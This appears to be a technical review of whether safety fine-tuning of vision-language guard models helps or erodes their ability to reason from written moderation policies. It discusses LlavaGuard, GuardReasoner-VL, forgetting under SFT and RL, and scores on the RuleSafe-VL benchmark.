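# Safety fine-tuning of vision-language models and its effect on reasoning from written policy rules

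## Guard models, written policies and the question at issue

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and the tokens already written. Companies and universities release general VLMs that can describe scenes, read documents and follow many kinds of instruction. Other groups then fine-tune these models, which means training them further on a narrower task. The general model they start from is called the base model.

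A guard model, also called a moderation model or guardrail, is a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether content is safe or breaks a policy. A platform can run one on the pictures its users upload, and a chatbot operator can run one on users' requests and the chatbot's replies. Meta's Llama Guard 4 does the latter. It filters text and images going into and out of a language model and labels them by a fixed list of hazard categories, according to *llama-guard-4-12b*, NVIDIA's documentation for the copy it hosts.

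Platforms differ in what they allow. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cannabis, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others, so the same picture may need opposite decisions in two places. Platforms write such differences into policies, which contain conditions and exceptions as well as bans. Yet Piao (2026) observes that developers typically design guardrails and their benchmarks around a single fixed policy with a pre-defined set of harms. Some recent guards instead take the policy as an input, including *SingGuard*, which accepts custom rules in ordinary language without retraining, and *PolicyShiftGuard-7B*.

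Harm recognition is the ability to detect harmful or sensitive material, regardless of the policy. Rule-conditioned reasoning is the ability to reach a decision by working out which of the supplied rules apply, how they interact, and whether there is enough evidence to decide. Guard training aims to improve harm recognition. It is an open question whether this training also improves rule-conditioned reasoning, damages it, or has no effect on it. The answer matters to anyone who edits a guard's policy and expects its decisions to change accordingly.

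### Tuning a guard and tuning an assistant

"Safety tuning" can refer to two procedures. One trains an assistant, the model that responds to users, to refuse harmful requests. The other trains a separate model to classify content and leaves the assistant unchanged.

*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for a separate guard model. Training an assistant to be safe imposes what researchers call an alignment tax, in which the assistant loses some of its creativity, helpfulness or reasoning. A guard model avoids this because the assistant's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay unchanged. But the guard is a fine-tuned VLM too, and the argument doesn't cover the effect of fine-tuning on the guard's own reasoning. A loss there would matter a good deal if the guard has to apply an exception, though it might not matter much if the guard only has to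 flag obvious gore.

Guard models and assistants also produce different outputs. When a refusal-trained assistant declines to discuss a photograph of a wound, it has not determined whether any rule forbids the photograph. Results about either kind of model therefore apply to the other only by analogy.

### How developers make a guard model

Most recipes use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL), or both. In SFT, the developer supplies an input and a target answer, and training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to reproduce the target token by token, including any explanation it contains. In RL, the model produces several answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict, RL reinforces a poor argument that ends in the right verdict as strongly as a good one.

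A group centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt developed LlavaGuard, which was trained with SFT alone. Helff and colleagues started with a research collection of morally charged photographs, added images from web searches until every category had at least 100, and labelled them by hand. Their default policy has nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. Each category lists what content should not contain and what it can contain. The disaster category, for instance, prohibits images of people who died or were harmed in a disaster but allows respectful news coverage.

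The model receives this policy in its prompt along with the image. It answers in JSON, a text format that software can parse, with three fields: a rating (safe or unsafe), a category, and a prose rationale. The rating comes first in the published template. Since a VLM generates text in order, a guard that follows the template has already given its rating when it starts writing the rationale.

The dataset has 5,466 labelled samples: 4,571 for training, 71 for evaluation during development and 824 for the final test. Unlike most guard data, it includes what the developers call policy exceptions. They took an image labelled unsafe, edited the policy so that the image's category no longer counted as a violation, and changed the label to safe. They also made versions in which the policy permitted up to three unrelated categories and the label stayed unsafe. Without these versions, a model could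 have learned that any mention of an exception means "safe".

About one sample in ten appears to have a label that an edit to the policy has reversed. This estimate is inferred from the breakdown by category and the published counts of 3,242 samples under the default policy and 2,224 under edited ones. These figures fit a scheme in which 556 unsafe images are each entered five times: once under the default policy, once with the image's own category permitted, and three times with only other categories permitted. Each edit permits a whole category, so the model can get the answer by naming the image's category and checking whether the policy lists it as permitted. None of the edits involves finer conditions like those in the default policy, such as the one for respectful news coverage.

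Helff and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of the September 11 attacks. LlavaGuard rates it unsafe under the default policy, in the disaster category. When the policy permits that category, LlavaGuard rates the photograph safe and cites the exception in its rationale. This change, and the fact that LlavaGuard gets most such exceptions right on its own test set, suggest that it applies the policy, but the rationale is weaker evidence of this than the rating. The developers used a larger VLM to write the training rationales and found that its output got worse on exception cases when it received the full policy. So they prompted it only for a two-sentence description of the image and its category, then appended a standard sentence stating that the policy permits the category and the image is therefore safe. LlavaGuard's rationale for the September 11 photograph ends with that sentence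 almost word for word.

The effect of tuning shows up only when a guard is compared with the exact model it was tuned from. LlavaGuard comes in 0.5B and 7B versions, named for their number of parameters (weights) in billions, and both are built on a VLM family called LLaVA-OneVision. AIML-TUDA, the account that distributes the weights, lists the 7B base as llava-onevision-qwen2-7b-ov in its model card (the description published with a model). The same group trained QwenGuard-3B and QwenGuard-7B from a different family, Qwen2.5-VL. Helff and colleagues state that each QwenGuard comes from the Qwen2.5-VL model of matching size, and AIML-TUDA's card for the 3B version specifies the instruction-following release, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. The base of QwenGuard-7B is therefore Qwen2.5-VL-7B, very probably in its Instruct release. QwenGuard-7B should be compared with that model, but LlavaGuard-7B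 should not, because any gap would mix the effect of tuning with the difference between two base models.

Liu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University trained GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model that reasons before it decides, from Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct at 3B and 7B. Their corpus is far larger, at about 123,000 samples: roughly 64,000 of text, 13,000 of images and 46,000 of text with images. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step reasoning trace for each sample, about 631,000 steps in all. The prompt included the correct labels and instructions to reach them without mentioning having seen them, so the traces justify answers that GPT-4o had already been given.

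Training then ran in two stages. In the SFT stage, the base model learned to reproduce the trace and the verdict over three passes through the corpus. For the RL stage, the developers ran the resulting model four times on every sample and kept only the samples it got wrong all four times. They combined some of these in pairs, joining the texts and merging the images, and labelled the result "harmful" if either part was harmful. The final RL set had 12,000 samples, a fifth of them combined. The model wrote 16 answers for each sample, and training favoured those that scored above the average for that group.

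The score depends on three things. The answer must have the required format. Given that, the model earns half a point for the right verdict on the user's request and half for the right verdict on the assistant's reply, which makes a safety score *s* between 0 and 1. The length of the reasoning then enters through the formula

*r* = (*s* − 1) / min(*l*, β)²

where *l* is the normalised length and β a cap. A fully correct answer receives zero whatever its length. A wrong answer receives a negative reward that shrinks as the reasoning grows, until the cap, so the model has a reason to think longer about cases it is getting wrong. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

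Under this recipe, the model must decide whether the request and the reply are "harmful or unharmful" from a prompt that contains no written policy, so any standard of harm has to come from the labels. The pairing step also builds in the rule that harmless material never makes harmful material beside it acceptable. This is a sensible defence against people who hide a harmful request in innocent text, but it conflicts with a policy under which a news report makes a bloody photograph acceptable. The recipe alone doesn't show how strongly the model generalises from this rule.

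### An injury photograph under five rules

Suppose a platform has the following policy.

1. Posts may not contain graphic photographs of injuries.
2. Posts that report news may contain them.
3. A photograph is graphic if it shows an open wound. In a feed for children, any visible blood is enough.
4. The news exception applies only in feeds for a general audience.
5. Posts may not show a private person's home address.

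The terms for breaking such a text into parts come from *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for policy reasoning in VLMs. An atomic rule is the smallest policy condition that a reviewer can check on a case by itself. Examples are "the photograph shows an open wound", "the post reports news" and "the feed is for children". The first concerns content and is visible in the picture. The second concerns the post's purpose and the third concerns the setting in which it appears, so neither need be visible in the picture.

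Atomic rules can be related in four ways. The news exception *overrides* the ban when both apply. The children's feed shifts the ban's *threshold*, so less blood triggers it. Rule 4 is a *gating* relation, because the news exception is available only when a general audience is present. The address rule and the ban on graphic photographs are *independent*, so a post may break both, and breaking one doesn't change how the other applies.

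Here is how the policy settles eight posts, none of which shows an address.

| Photograph | Feed | Purpose of the post | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open wound | General | News | Allowed |
| Open wound | General | Shock | Not allowed |
| Open wound | Children | News | Not allowed |
| Grazed knee, a little blood | General | Family album | Allowed |
| Grazed knee, a little blood | Children | Family album | Not allowed |
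| Open wound | General | Unknown | Underdetermined |
| Open wound | Unknown | News | Underdetermined |
| Open wound | Children | Unknown | Not allowed |

A case is underdetermined when missing context, such as audience or purpose, could change the correct decision. In the last row, the purpose is also unknown, but the case is not underdetermined. The news exception is unavailable in a children's feed, so every possible purpose leads to the same decision and a reviewer can decide at once. A reviewer therefore has to notice what context is missing and work out whether it could change the decision.

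A guard that recognises and blocks every open wound but lets grazed knees through would decide four of the eight posts correctly. It would wrongly block the news photograph in the general feed, despite identifying the injury correctly, and wrongly pass the grazed knee in the children's feed. It would also block the two posts that nobody can yet decide. Its answer on the third row would be right, but would be the same if rules 2 to 5 were deleted. Lu and colleagues criticise most moderation benchmarks on these grounds, because a model can give the correct final label without using the policy.

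### F1 and Macro-F1

The way researchers score guards can hide the problem further. Precision is the share of a model's "harmful" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of truly harmful items that it catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both are high. Liu and colleagues compute it with "harmful" as the class to detect.

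If a policy forbids 90 of 100 graphic photographs and allows the other 10 under an exception, a guard that blocks all 100 has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95, even though it never applies the exception. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted equally. The guard's F1 for the class "allowed" is 0 because it never correctly allows a photograph, so its Macro-F1 is only about 0.47. Lu and colleagues use Macro-F1 because some of the answers in their tasks are much rarer than others.

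GuardReasoner-VL's 7B model averages an F1 of 79.1 across eight benchmarks of harmful requests, compared with 56.5 for its base model. This large gain shows that training improved harm recognition on those benchmarks. But the guard's prompt contained no written policy, so the results don't show whether the model's reasoning about rules got better, got worse or stayed the same.

### Four possible results of tuning

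A tester can tell these apart with a policy swap, which keeps the content the same and changes the policy in a way that changes the correct answer. In the example, deleting rule 2 changes the correct answer for the news photograph in the general feed from allowed to forbidden. The tester runs such pairs on both the guard and its base model, and compares how often each gets both versions right.

If guard training *transfers*, the guard beats its base model on the swaps, and the gain should extend to kinds of rule absent from its training. LlavaGuard was trained on sentences that permit a whole category, so success on more sentences of that form could mean only that it learned the form. Success on a rule with a new threshold for children would be much better evidence of transfer.

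Under *non-transfer*, the guard recognises more harm than its base model and handles policy swaps no better or worse. Such a guard is an improvement for a platform whose policy never changes, but its operator has no reason to expect the tuning to help with exceptions.

*Erosion* means that tuning has removed some of the ability. The guard does worse than its base model on the swaps, even when the tester rewords the prompt or asks for the answer in another format. Liu and colleagues found that narrow tuning can weaken moderation itself: fine-tuning on images alone made their model worse at moderating text. But that is a loss of harm recognition in another medium, and it does not show whether policy reading also suffers.

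With *masking*, the guard's ordinary answers are also worse than its base model's, but the guard still has the ability and doesn't show it in its output. GuardReasoner-VL was trained to finish every answer with "harmful" or "unharmful", once for the request and once for the reply. If asked whether the wounded cyclist's picture is allowed, forbidden or underdetermined, it may well return those labels instead. A low score would then reflect the trained answer format. If the ability is masked, the score should recover when the tester elicits the answer differently, for example by asking for one atomic rule at a time or by putting a few worked cases in the prompt. An operator may need only a better prompt to recover a masked ability, while an eroded one needs different training.

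Fine-tuning may affect a single guard model differently depending on the type of rule. LlavaGuard's training included many exceptions that override a ban but none that shift a threshold for a younger audience, so it could plausibly get better at applying the first kind while staying the same or getting worse at the second.

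## Theory: what training under one policy does and does not teach

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a guard on thousands of posts and puts the same five rules about injury photographs in every prompt. SFT adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over the training examples, of

−log p(*y* | *x*, policy)

where *x* is the post, *y* is the correct answer and p is the probability the model gives that answer. This quantity is the log loss. It is zero when the model is certain of the right answer and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

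Suppose one model works out its verdict from the written rules, while another has learned which posts these five rules allow and ignores the policy text. If both give the same answers with the same probabilities on every training prompt, they have the same loss, so if one has reached the minimum, the other has too. They differ only when someone edits the policy. If someone deletes rule 2, the first model starts to block the news photograph and the second still allows it. The training data doesn't favour either model, and more data of the same kind won't help, because the two models agree on every new example as well.

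The cost of ignoring the policy has a general form. The lowest loss open to a policy-blind model exceeds the lowest loss open to a policy-reading one by

H(*y* | *x*) − H(*y* | *x*, policy)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer given what stands after the bar. The difference measures how much the policy adds to what the post already reveals about the answer. With a single policy throughout, it is zero.

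### Whether training finds the shortcut

Training won't necessarily find a shortcut just because one is available. The closest example comes from text models playing games. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then tested the models with prompts that renamed the moves, for instance 1 for up and 2 for down. Early in training the models mostly used the new names, but they quickly lost this ability as training continued. To find out why, the researchers built a fake version of the game that displayed the new names but accepted only the old ones. Success in the fake version closely tracked success in the ordinary game, so the models could still play but were ignoring the instruction to use the new names. When the researchers drew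 new random words for the moves in each training example, performance on unseen names rose sharply and success in the fake game collapsed.

Something similar happens to classifiers. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained language models to flag harmful conversations with a one-token answer, then asked them whether the user in similar conversations was French. The trained models often still answered "yes" for the harmful conversations, although they had answered the new question correctly before training. But training on cyber harm also helped with a different question about different material, whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous, and gave 75% of the gain from training on that task directly. Models seem to fall back on the question they were trained on when the content looks familiar but the question has changed,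 as it does for a guard model when its operator edits the policy.

### Matched pairs and category waivers

To make the shortcut costly, a developer can show the same image twice, once under a policy that permits it and once under a policy that blocks it. A policy-blind model must treat the two prompts alike. If it always gives one verdict, it gets exactly one of the two right, and guessing does no better on average. If it gives "blocked" a probability *q* both times, its average log loss on the pair is

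−½ [log *q* + log(1 − *q*)] ≥ log 2 ≈ 0.69

because *q*(1 − *q*) is never more than ¼. The model reaches this floor at *q* = ½, while a model that reads the policy can bring the loss to zero.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *PolicyShiftGuard*: when the visual evidence is identical, a generic cue of danger can't determine the right answer in both cases. They also point out that varied policies are not enough. In their first stage of training, they shuffle the order and identifiers of the rules, which stops the model from relying on a rule's position, but they note that this doesn't force it to reverse a decision about the same image. A likely reason is that if each picture appears only once, a large model can memorise its label and reach a low training loss without using the policy, however varied the policies are. A matched pair prevents this by giving one picture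 two labels. Their second stage therefore uses matched pairs, with an added loss that compares the two members.

LlavaGuard's training data fall between a fixed policy and a full set of matched pairs. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes LlavaGuard as adapting by category exemption, with changes possible only within a fixed list of categories. Under the scheme inferred earlier, each of 556 unsafe images appears four times labeled "unsafe" and once labeled "safe". A model that ignored the policy could get 80% of these entries right by always answering "unsafe", and its lowest possible log loss on them would be about 0.50. Over the whole dataset, it could reach roughly 90% accuracy. Training on these data therefore penalizes a model for ignoring the policy, but less than training on balanced pairs would.

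The model could also learn a second shortcut, which is to look up the image's category in the list of permitted ones. Training data can rule out only strategies that fail on some training example, and this one never fails on a waiver. A model that relies on it could correctly apply "graphic injuries are permitted" and still fail on rule 4, which limits the news exception to general feeds.

How much variety is enough has to be tested. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, studied a toy task in which models rewrite strings of symbols according to an instruction. Models began to follow unseen instructions only once the training instructions were diverse enough, even with very few examples of each. By analogy, a developer training a guard model would gain more from many kinds of rule than from many images under a few rules.

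### What erosion requires

By itself, this argument predicts that what a guard learns under one policy will not transfer to other policies. It does not imply that the guard gets worse at reading policies. The base model can already follow written instructions to some degree, and under a fixed policy, a model can reach the same minimum loss whether it uses the policy text or ignores it. Minimizing the loss therefore does not require a model that uses the text to stop using it.

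Erosion also requires training to change the model's behaviour on prompts that were not in the training data. This is possible because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that corrects a verdict under one policy can alter verdicts under another. How far the weights move depends on the probability the model already assigns to the correct output. The SFT gradient for each possible output is its current probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the rest. An example therefore produces almost no change if the base model already gives the correct output a probability near 1, and a large change if that probability is near 0.

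*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most forgetting to "confident conflicts", which are tokens where the model strongly favours something other than the training answer. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. For a guard model, conflicts could come from labels that contradict a sensible reading of the policy, or from explanations in wording the base model would never use.

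Training examples that a model can answer without reading the policy may gradually weaken its use of the policy. Goyal and others, cited in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), found that a model relies more on its stored knowledge when many training examples have answers it already knows. A policy that matches common opinion about harm supplies many such examples, since the model can judge gore without consulting the rules. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that examples whose answers depend on supplied text are rare in three ordinary instruction datasets, and suggests that models learn from this to give such text less weight. A guard corpus with a fixed policy is a more extreme case, because no answer in it depends on a change in the policy. These studies concern documents supplied to text models, so it is a hypothesis that their findings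 apply to guards.

### Why RL may change a model less

The usual measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a base distribution p₀ and a tuned distribution p, it is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(*y*) log [p₀(*y*) / p(*y*)]

summed over possible answers, and it is zero only when the two agree. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this quantity, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets of its old ones. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% in the small experiment. Erosion is therefore better thought of as a change in behaviour than as a distance travelled by the weights.

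Their theory explains why RL should keep KL small. Let a reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be the set of correct answers. RL samples from the model and in effect keeps the samples in *S*, which gives the target

*q*(*y*) = p(*y*) / p(*S*) for *y* in *S*

and zero elsewhere. Among all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL(*q* ‖ p), namely −log p(*S*). The update then moves the model towards *q*, and the cycle repeats. Under certain conditions the process converges to the correct model closest to the starting point. SFT moves the model towards whatever distribution the annotator supplied, which may lie much further away.

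Suppose a base model reaches the correct verdict on a photograph 80% of the time, in many wordings. The RL target keeps the correct wordings in their original proportions, so its divergence from the base model is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If the SFT target is a single fixed explanation to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 6.9.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes a class of models that neural networks don't generally belong to. They also built an "oracle" SFT dataset whose labels were as close as possible to the base model's own behaviour, and training on it caused less forgetting than RL did. The choice of training target is what protects the model from forgetting, and RL happens to train towards a good one.

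*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour, with weight β on the old. When the two don't overlap, the loss for SFT on new data alone contains the term log[1/(1 − β)], which is smallest at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour. If a share λ of the data shows the old behaviour, the model keeps weight λ on it. The paper's version of RL also preserves the old behaviour, but its training target explicitly includes that behaviour. A reward for correct verdicts under one policy doesn't include the old behaviour, so this result supports RL with a penalty for moving away from the base model more than it supports RL in general.

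*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler classifier to explain the difference between SFT and RL. It splits each update into a part that changes which class the model chooses and a part that changes how it words the answer. If P is the current probability of the correct class, the first part is proportional to 1 − P under SFT and to P(1 − P) under RL. Both push in the same direction, but at P = 0.01 the RL step is a hundred times smaller. SFT's errors come from the second part, because SFT also fits the teacher's preferred wordings, which can shift the boundary between classes even when every demonstration is correct. In this model, those errors return to zero with small enough steps and enough training. They also occur only when a class has several correct wordings, so RL loses this advantage for a guard that answers with one fixed word per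 class, though it still takes smaller steps on confident errors.

RL under a fixed policy doesn't teach a model to read policies, however. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that SFT retains only the strategies in its demonstrations, while RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training tasks. Under a fixed policy, reading the policy text and ignoring it both work, so RL should leave policy reading roughly as common as it was in the base model. That would prevent policy reading from eroding but wouldn't produce transfer to new policies.

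Other work disputes that RL prevents much forgetting at all. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained VLMs with RL on a sequence of five recent visual reasoning tasks and found severe forgetting. They argue that KL on the new task is a good guide only when the old and new tasks resemble each other, and they prove a bound that uses the old task instead:

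change in old-task score ≤ *B* √(*T* *D* / 2)

Here *B* is the range of possible scores, *T* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D* is the average KL per token between the old and new models on the old task's prompts. For a guard, the "old task" is judging content under other policies. With a one-token verdict scored 0 or 1, a *D* of 0.02 limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points. A tester would have to measure *D* on prompts with changed policies, because a low value under the training policy doesn't limit the change under other policies. A high value doesn't prove that accuracy fell, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

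RL can even cause losses on the prompts it trains on. In one set of mathematics runs in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), models kept learning to solve new training problems while losing the ability to solve others, which limited the overall gain. KL may also miss important changes inside the network. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL model preserved more of the base model's internal components for a task than an SFT model did, even though the RL model had a larger KL. They measured KL on the old tasks and started RL from the SFT model, so the result doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. RL plausibly erodes existing abilities less than SFT does, but this depends on the target, the form of the answer and how much the new prompts resemble the old.

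### Predictions

The theory makes several predictions about guards and the exact base models they came from.

1. Fixed-policy training should improve verdicts under the training policy and bring no gain on policy swaps. A clear gain on swaps would count against the shortcut argument.
2. Guards trained on category waivers should improve on new waivers and show little or no gain on thresholds, gating or combinations of rules.
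3. For the same number of examples, matched pairs should teach policy reading better than varied policies with a different image each time.
4. Erosion should increase with the conflict between the training answers and the base model's confident beliefs. SFT on another model's explanations should therefore cause more of it than SFT on correct explanations sampled from the base model itself.
5. Fixed-policy RL should cause less erosion than SFT, with a smaller gap when the whole answer is one word. It should not produce more transfer.
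6. Training on a single constant label should do the most damage. If every answer is "safe", a model can reach zero loss while ignoring the image as well as the policy, so it may lose harm recognition too. The damage should be worst under SFT when the base model confidently disagrees with the label. RL should do less, because a model that almost never answers "safe" to a violent image gives RL few correct samples to reinforce. Piao and colleagues created the conditions for this test with a policy under which all their images are safe.

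## A diagnostic benchmark of policy structure: RuleSafe-VL

RuleSafe-VL, the benchmark that supplied the terms for the injury policy, tests both whether models reach the right verdict and whether they can work through a policy's rules. Lu and colleagues at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications released it in May 2026 and ran ten VLMs on it, including two guards, GuardReasoner-VL-3B and LlavaGuard-7B. Both guards did far worse than general models at working out how rules affect one another, and the researchers suggest that guard training may be the cause. However, they report results for the base model of only one guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B. That guard scored lower than its base model, but the wording of the prompt makes it hard to tell whether it lost an ability or stopped showing it.

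### From platform policies to labelled cases

Lu and colleagues collected 186 statements about nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from the public policies of large platforms, including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They dropped anything that a reviewer could not check from a post and its stated context, such as appeals procedures and rules about a user's history. Merging statements with the same meaning left 24.

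Two trained annotators independently split these statements into atomic rules and labelled the relations between them, and a third expert settled their disagreements. This produced 93 atomic rules: 37 about content, 24 about context such as the audience, and 32 about the purpose of a post. The 92 relations consist of 31 overrides, 24 threshold shifts, 24 independent pairs and 13 gating relations.

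The annotators agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for rule types and 0.76 for relation types. Most disagreements about relations were over whether to label one a threshold shift or one of the neighbouring types, gating and override. These boundaries are hard even for trained people with written guidance, and the tested models get only a one-line definition of each type.

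The relations are also quite regular. In 30 of the 31 overrides, a purpose rule overrides a content rule, as the news exception overrides the ban on graphic photographs. In 18 of the 24 threshold shifts, a context rule moves the threshold of a content rule, as the children's feed does. A model could therefore guess many relation types from the kinds of rule involved, without reading how the policy connects them. A high score on relations is a little less impressive as a result, and a score near zero is more surprising.

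RuleSafe-VL contains 2,166 cases, each an image with accompanying text, of which 918 are decidable and 1,248 are underdetermined. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each gave two provisional judgments on every candidate case. Experts decided the cases on which the four judgments differed, discarded those that stayed ambiguous, and audited 300 of the unanimous ones. One of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, is closely related to a model that helped with the labelling, which could favour it slightly. People assigned the relation labels without help from AI models.

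### Four tasks

RuleSafe-VL breaks a moderation decision into four tasks.

1. *Rule identification.* The model receives the policy, its atomic rules, an image and the accompanying text, and lists the rules that the case activates. For a news photograph of an open wound, the list should include "the photograph shows an open wound" and "the post reports news".
2. *Relation recovery.* The model receives only the policy and its atomic rules, with no image, and lists the pairs of related rules and the type of each relation. For the injury policy, it should report that the news exception overrides the ban.
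3. *Sufficiency.* The model receives the policy, an image and its text, and answers "decidable" or "underdetermined".
4. *Context resolution.* The model receives an underdetermined case with the missing context filled in, and decides whether the post complies. The audience is general or child-oriented, and the purpose is medical, educational, public safety or none.

Lu and colleagues score all four tasks by Macro-F1. For context resolution, they also report the share of cases in which the model is right under every context supplied for the same post. To provide a human reference, two experts answered a sample of 450 cases that they had not adjudicated.

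| Model | Relation recovery | Rule identification | Sufficiency | Context resolution | All contexts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86.7 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | 56.8 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 | 63.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35.2 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 33.2 |
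| InternVL3.5-8B | 34.3 | 58.4 | 60.1 | 53.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 35.8 | 2.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 6.6 | – | 45.6 | – | – |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 4.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8 |

No model comes close to the experts on any task. The frontier scores date from spring 2026, and there appear to be no results for later models, so the gap may have narrowed. The paper also has some inconsistencies, such as attributing the relation score of 55.5 to GPT-5.4 in its main table but to GPT-5.5 in its appendix.

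GuardReasoner-VL-3B has dashes for rule identification and context resolution because Lu and colleagues could not score its answers. It answered "harmful" or "unharmful" instead of using the required format. This does not show whether the model had lost these abilities or whether its trained answer format masked them.

### Content, context and purpose

On rules about content, LlavaGuard-7B scores 83.7, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 82.8 and Gemini 3.1 82.5, while the smaller general models range from 62.4 to 76.9. LlavaGuard matches the best frontier models on this measure with only 7B parameters, which is good evidence that guard training improves harm recognition.

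LlavaGuard's score falls to 57.2 on rules about context and 35.9 on rules about purpose. Most models score lower on rules about purpose than on rules about content, but LlavaGuard's drop of nearly 48 points is the largest. The general models drop by 6 to 31 points. A guard with LlavaGuard's scores would detect the open wound but miss the evidence that the post is a news report.

Part of this drop may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the labels. The prompt defines a rule as activated if the case is "relevant to the conditions described in that rule". The annotators were stricter and marked a purpose rule as active only if the case gave direct evidence of that purpose. The news exception is relevant to a wound photograph with no caption, so a model that followed the prompt literally would list the exception and lose marks. The mismatch affects every model in the table, and probably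 affects the purpose rules most, because posts often don't state their purpose.

### Finding each guard's base model

Lu and colleagues compare LlavaGuard-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B because the two models are the same size. LlavaGuard scores higher on rule identification (55.9 vs. 47.0) but much lower on relation recovery (4.7 vs. 25.6). They conclude that safety tuning can improve recognition while "weakening, or at least failing to preserve, explicit policy-structure reasoning". Both phrasings imply erosion, because a model can only fail to preserve an ability it had before. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that guard training does not necessarily transfer to recovering relations.

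The comparison can't support the claim of erosion, because LlavaGuard-7B was not built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its base model depends on the release, and Lu and colleagues do not specify which one they tested. Helff and colleagues built the current version on LLaVA-OneVision. The original version appears to be built on an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. AIML-TUDA's instructions for running it load that model's tokenizer, and the supplement to a 2024 workshop paper by Helff and colleagues uses LLaVA-1.5-7B as the guard's baseline. Lu and colleagues tested neither LLaVA model.

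General models of similar size can differ greatly without any guard training. Qwen3-VL-8B beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the same company, by 16 points on rule identification and 11.5 on relation recovery. LlavaGuard's 8.9-point lead on rule identification is smaller than the gap between the two Qwen models. Its deficit of about 21 points on relation recovery is larger than theirs, but it is impossible to tell how much of it the tuning caused without a score for LlavaGuard's base model. That base, an older LLaVA model, might have scored close to zero on relation recovery before tuning.

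GuardReasoner-VL-3B allows a better comparison because Lu and colleagues also tested its base, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Their table omits the word "Instruct", but this is almost certainly the instruction-following release that the guard came from, since it answers detailed prompts in a set format. On relation recovery, the base model scores 19.8 and the guard 6.6, a loss of 13.2 points. This is the paper's only comparison of a guard with its own base on relation recovery.

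The training recipe makes a large change in behaviour plausible. Liu and colleagues updated all of the model's weights during SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning traces, and their RL stage omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to the theory in the previous section, updating all the weights during SFT is associated with forgetting, and such a penalty protects against it. But the recipe could also have made the model strongly inclined to answer in one format, and the details of the relation scores suggest that this may be part of the explanation.

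### Why both guards score only on gating

The relation scores break down by type as follows, with the number of relations of each type in brackets.

| Model | Independent (24) | Gating (13) | Threshold (24) | Override (31) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.0 | 17.6 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 19.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 25.9 | 38.4 | 38.2 | 25.6 |
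| LlavaGuard-7B | 0.0 | 18.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 48.7 | 88.6 | 52.9 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

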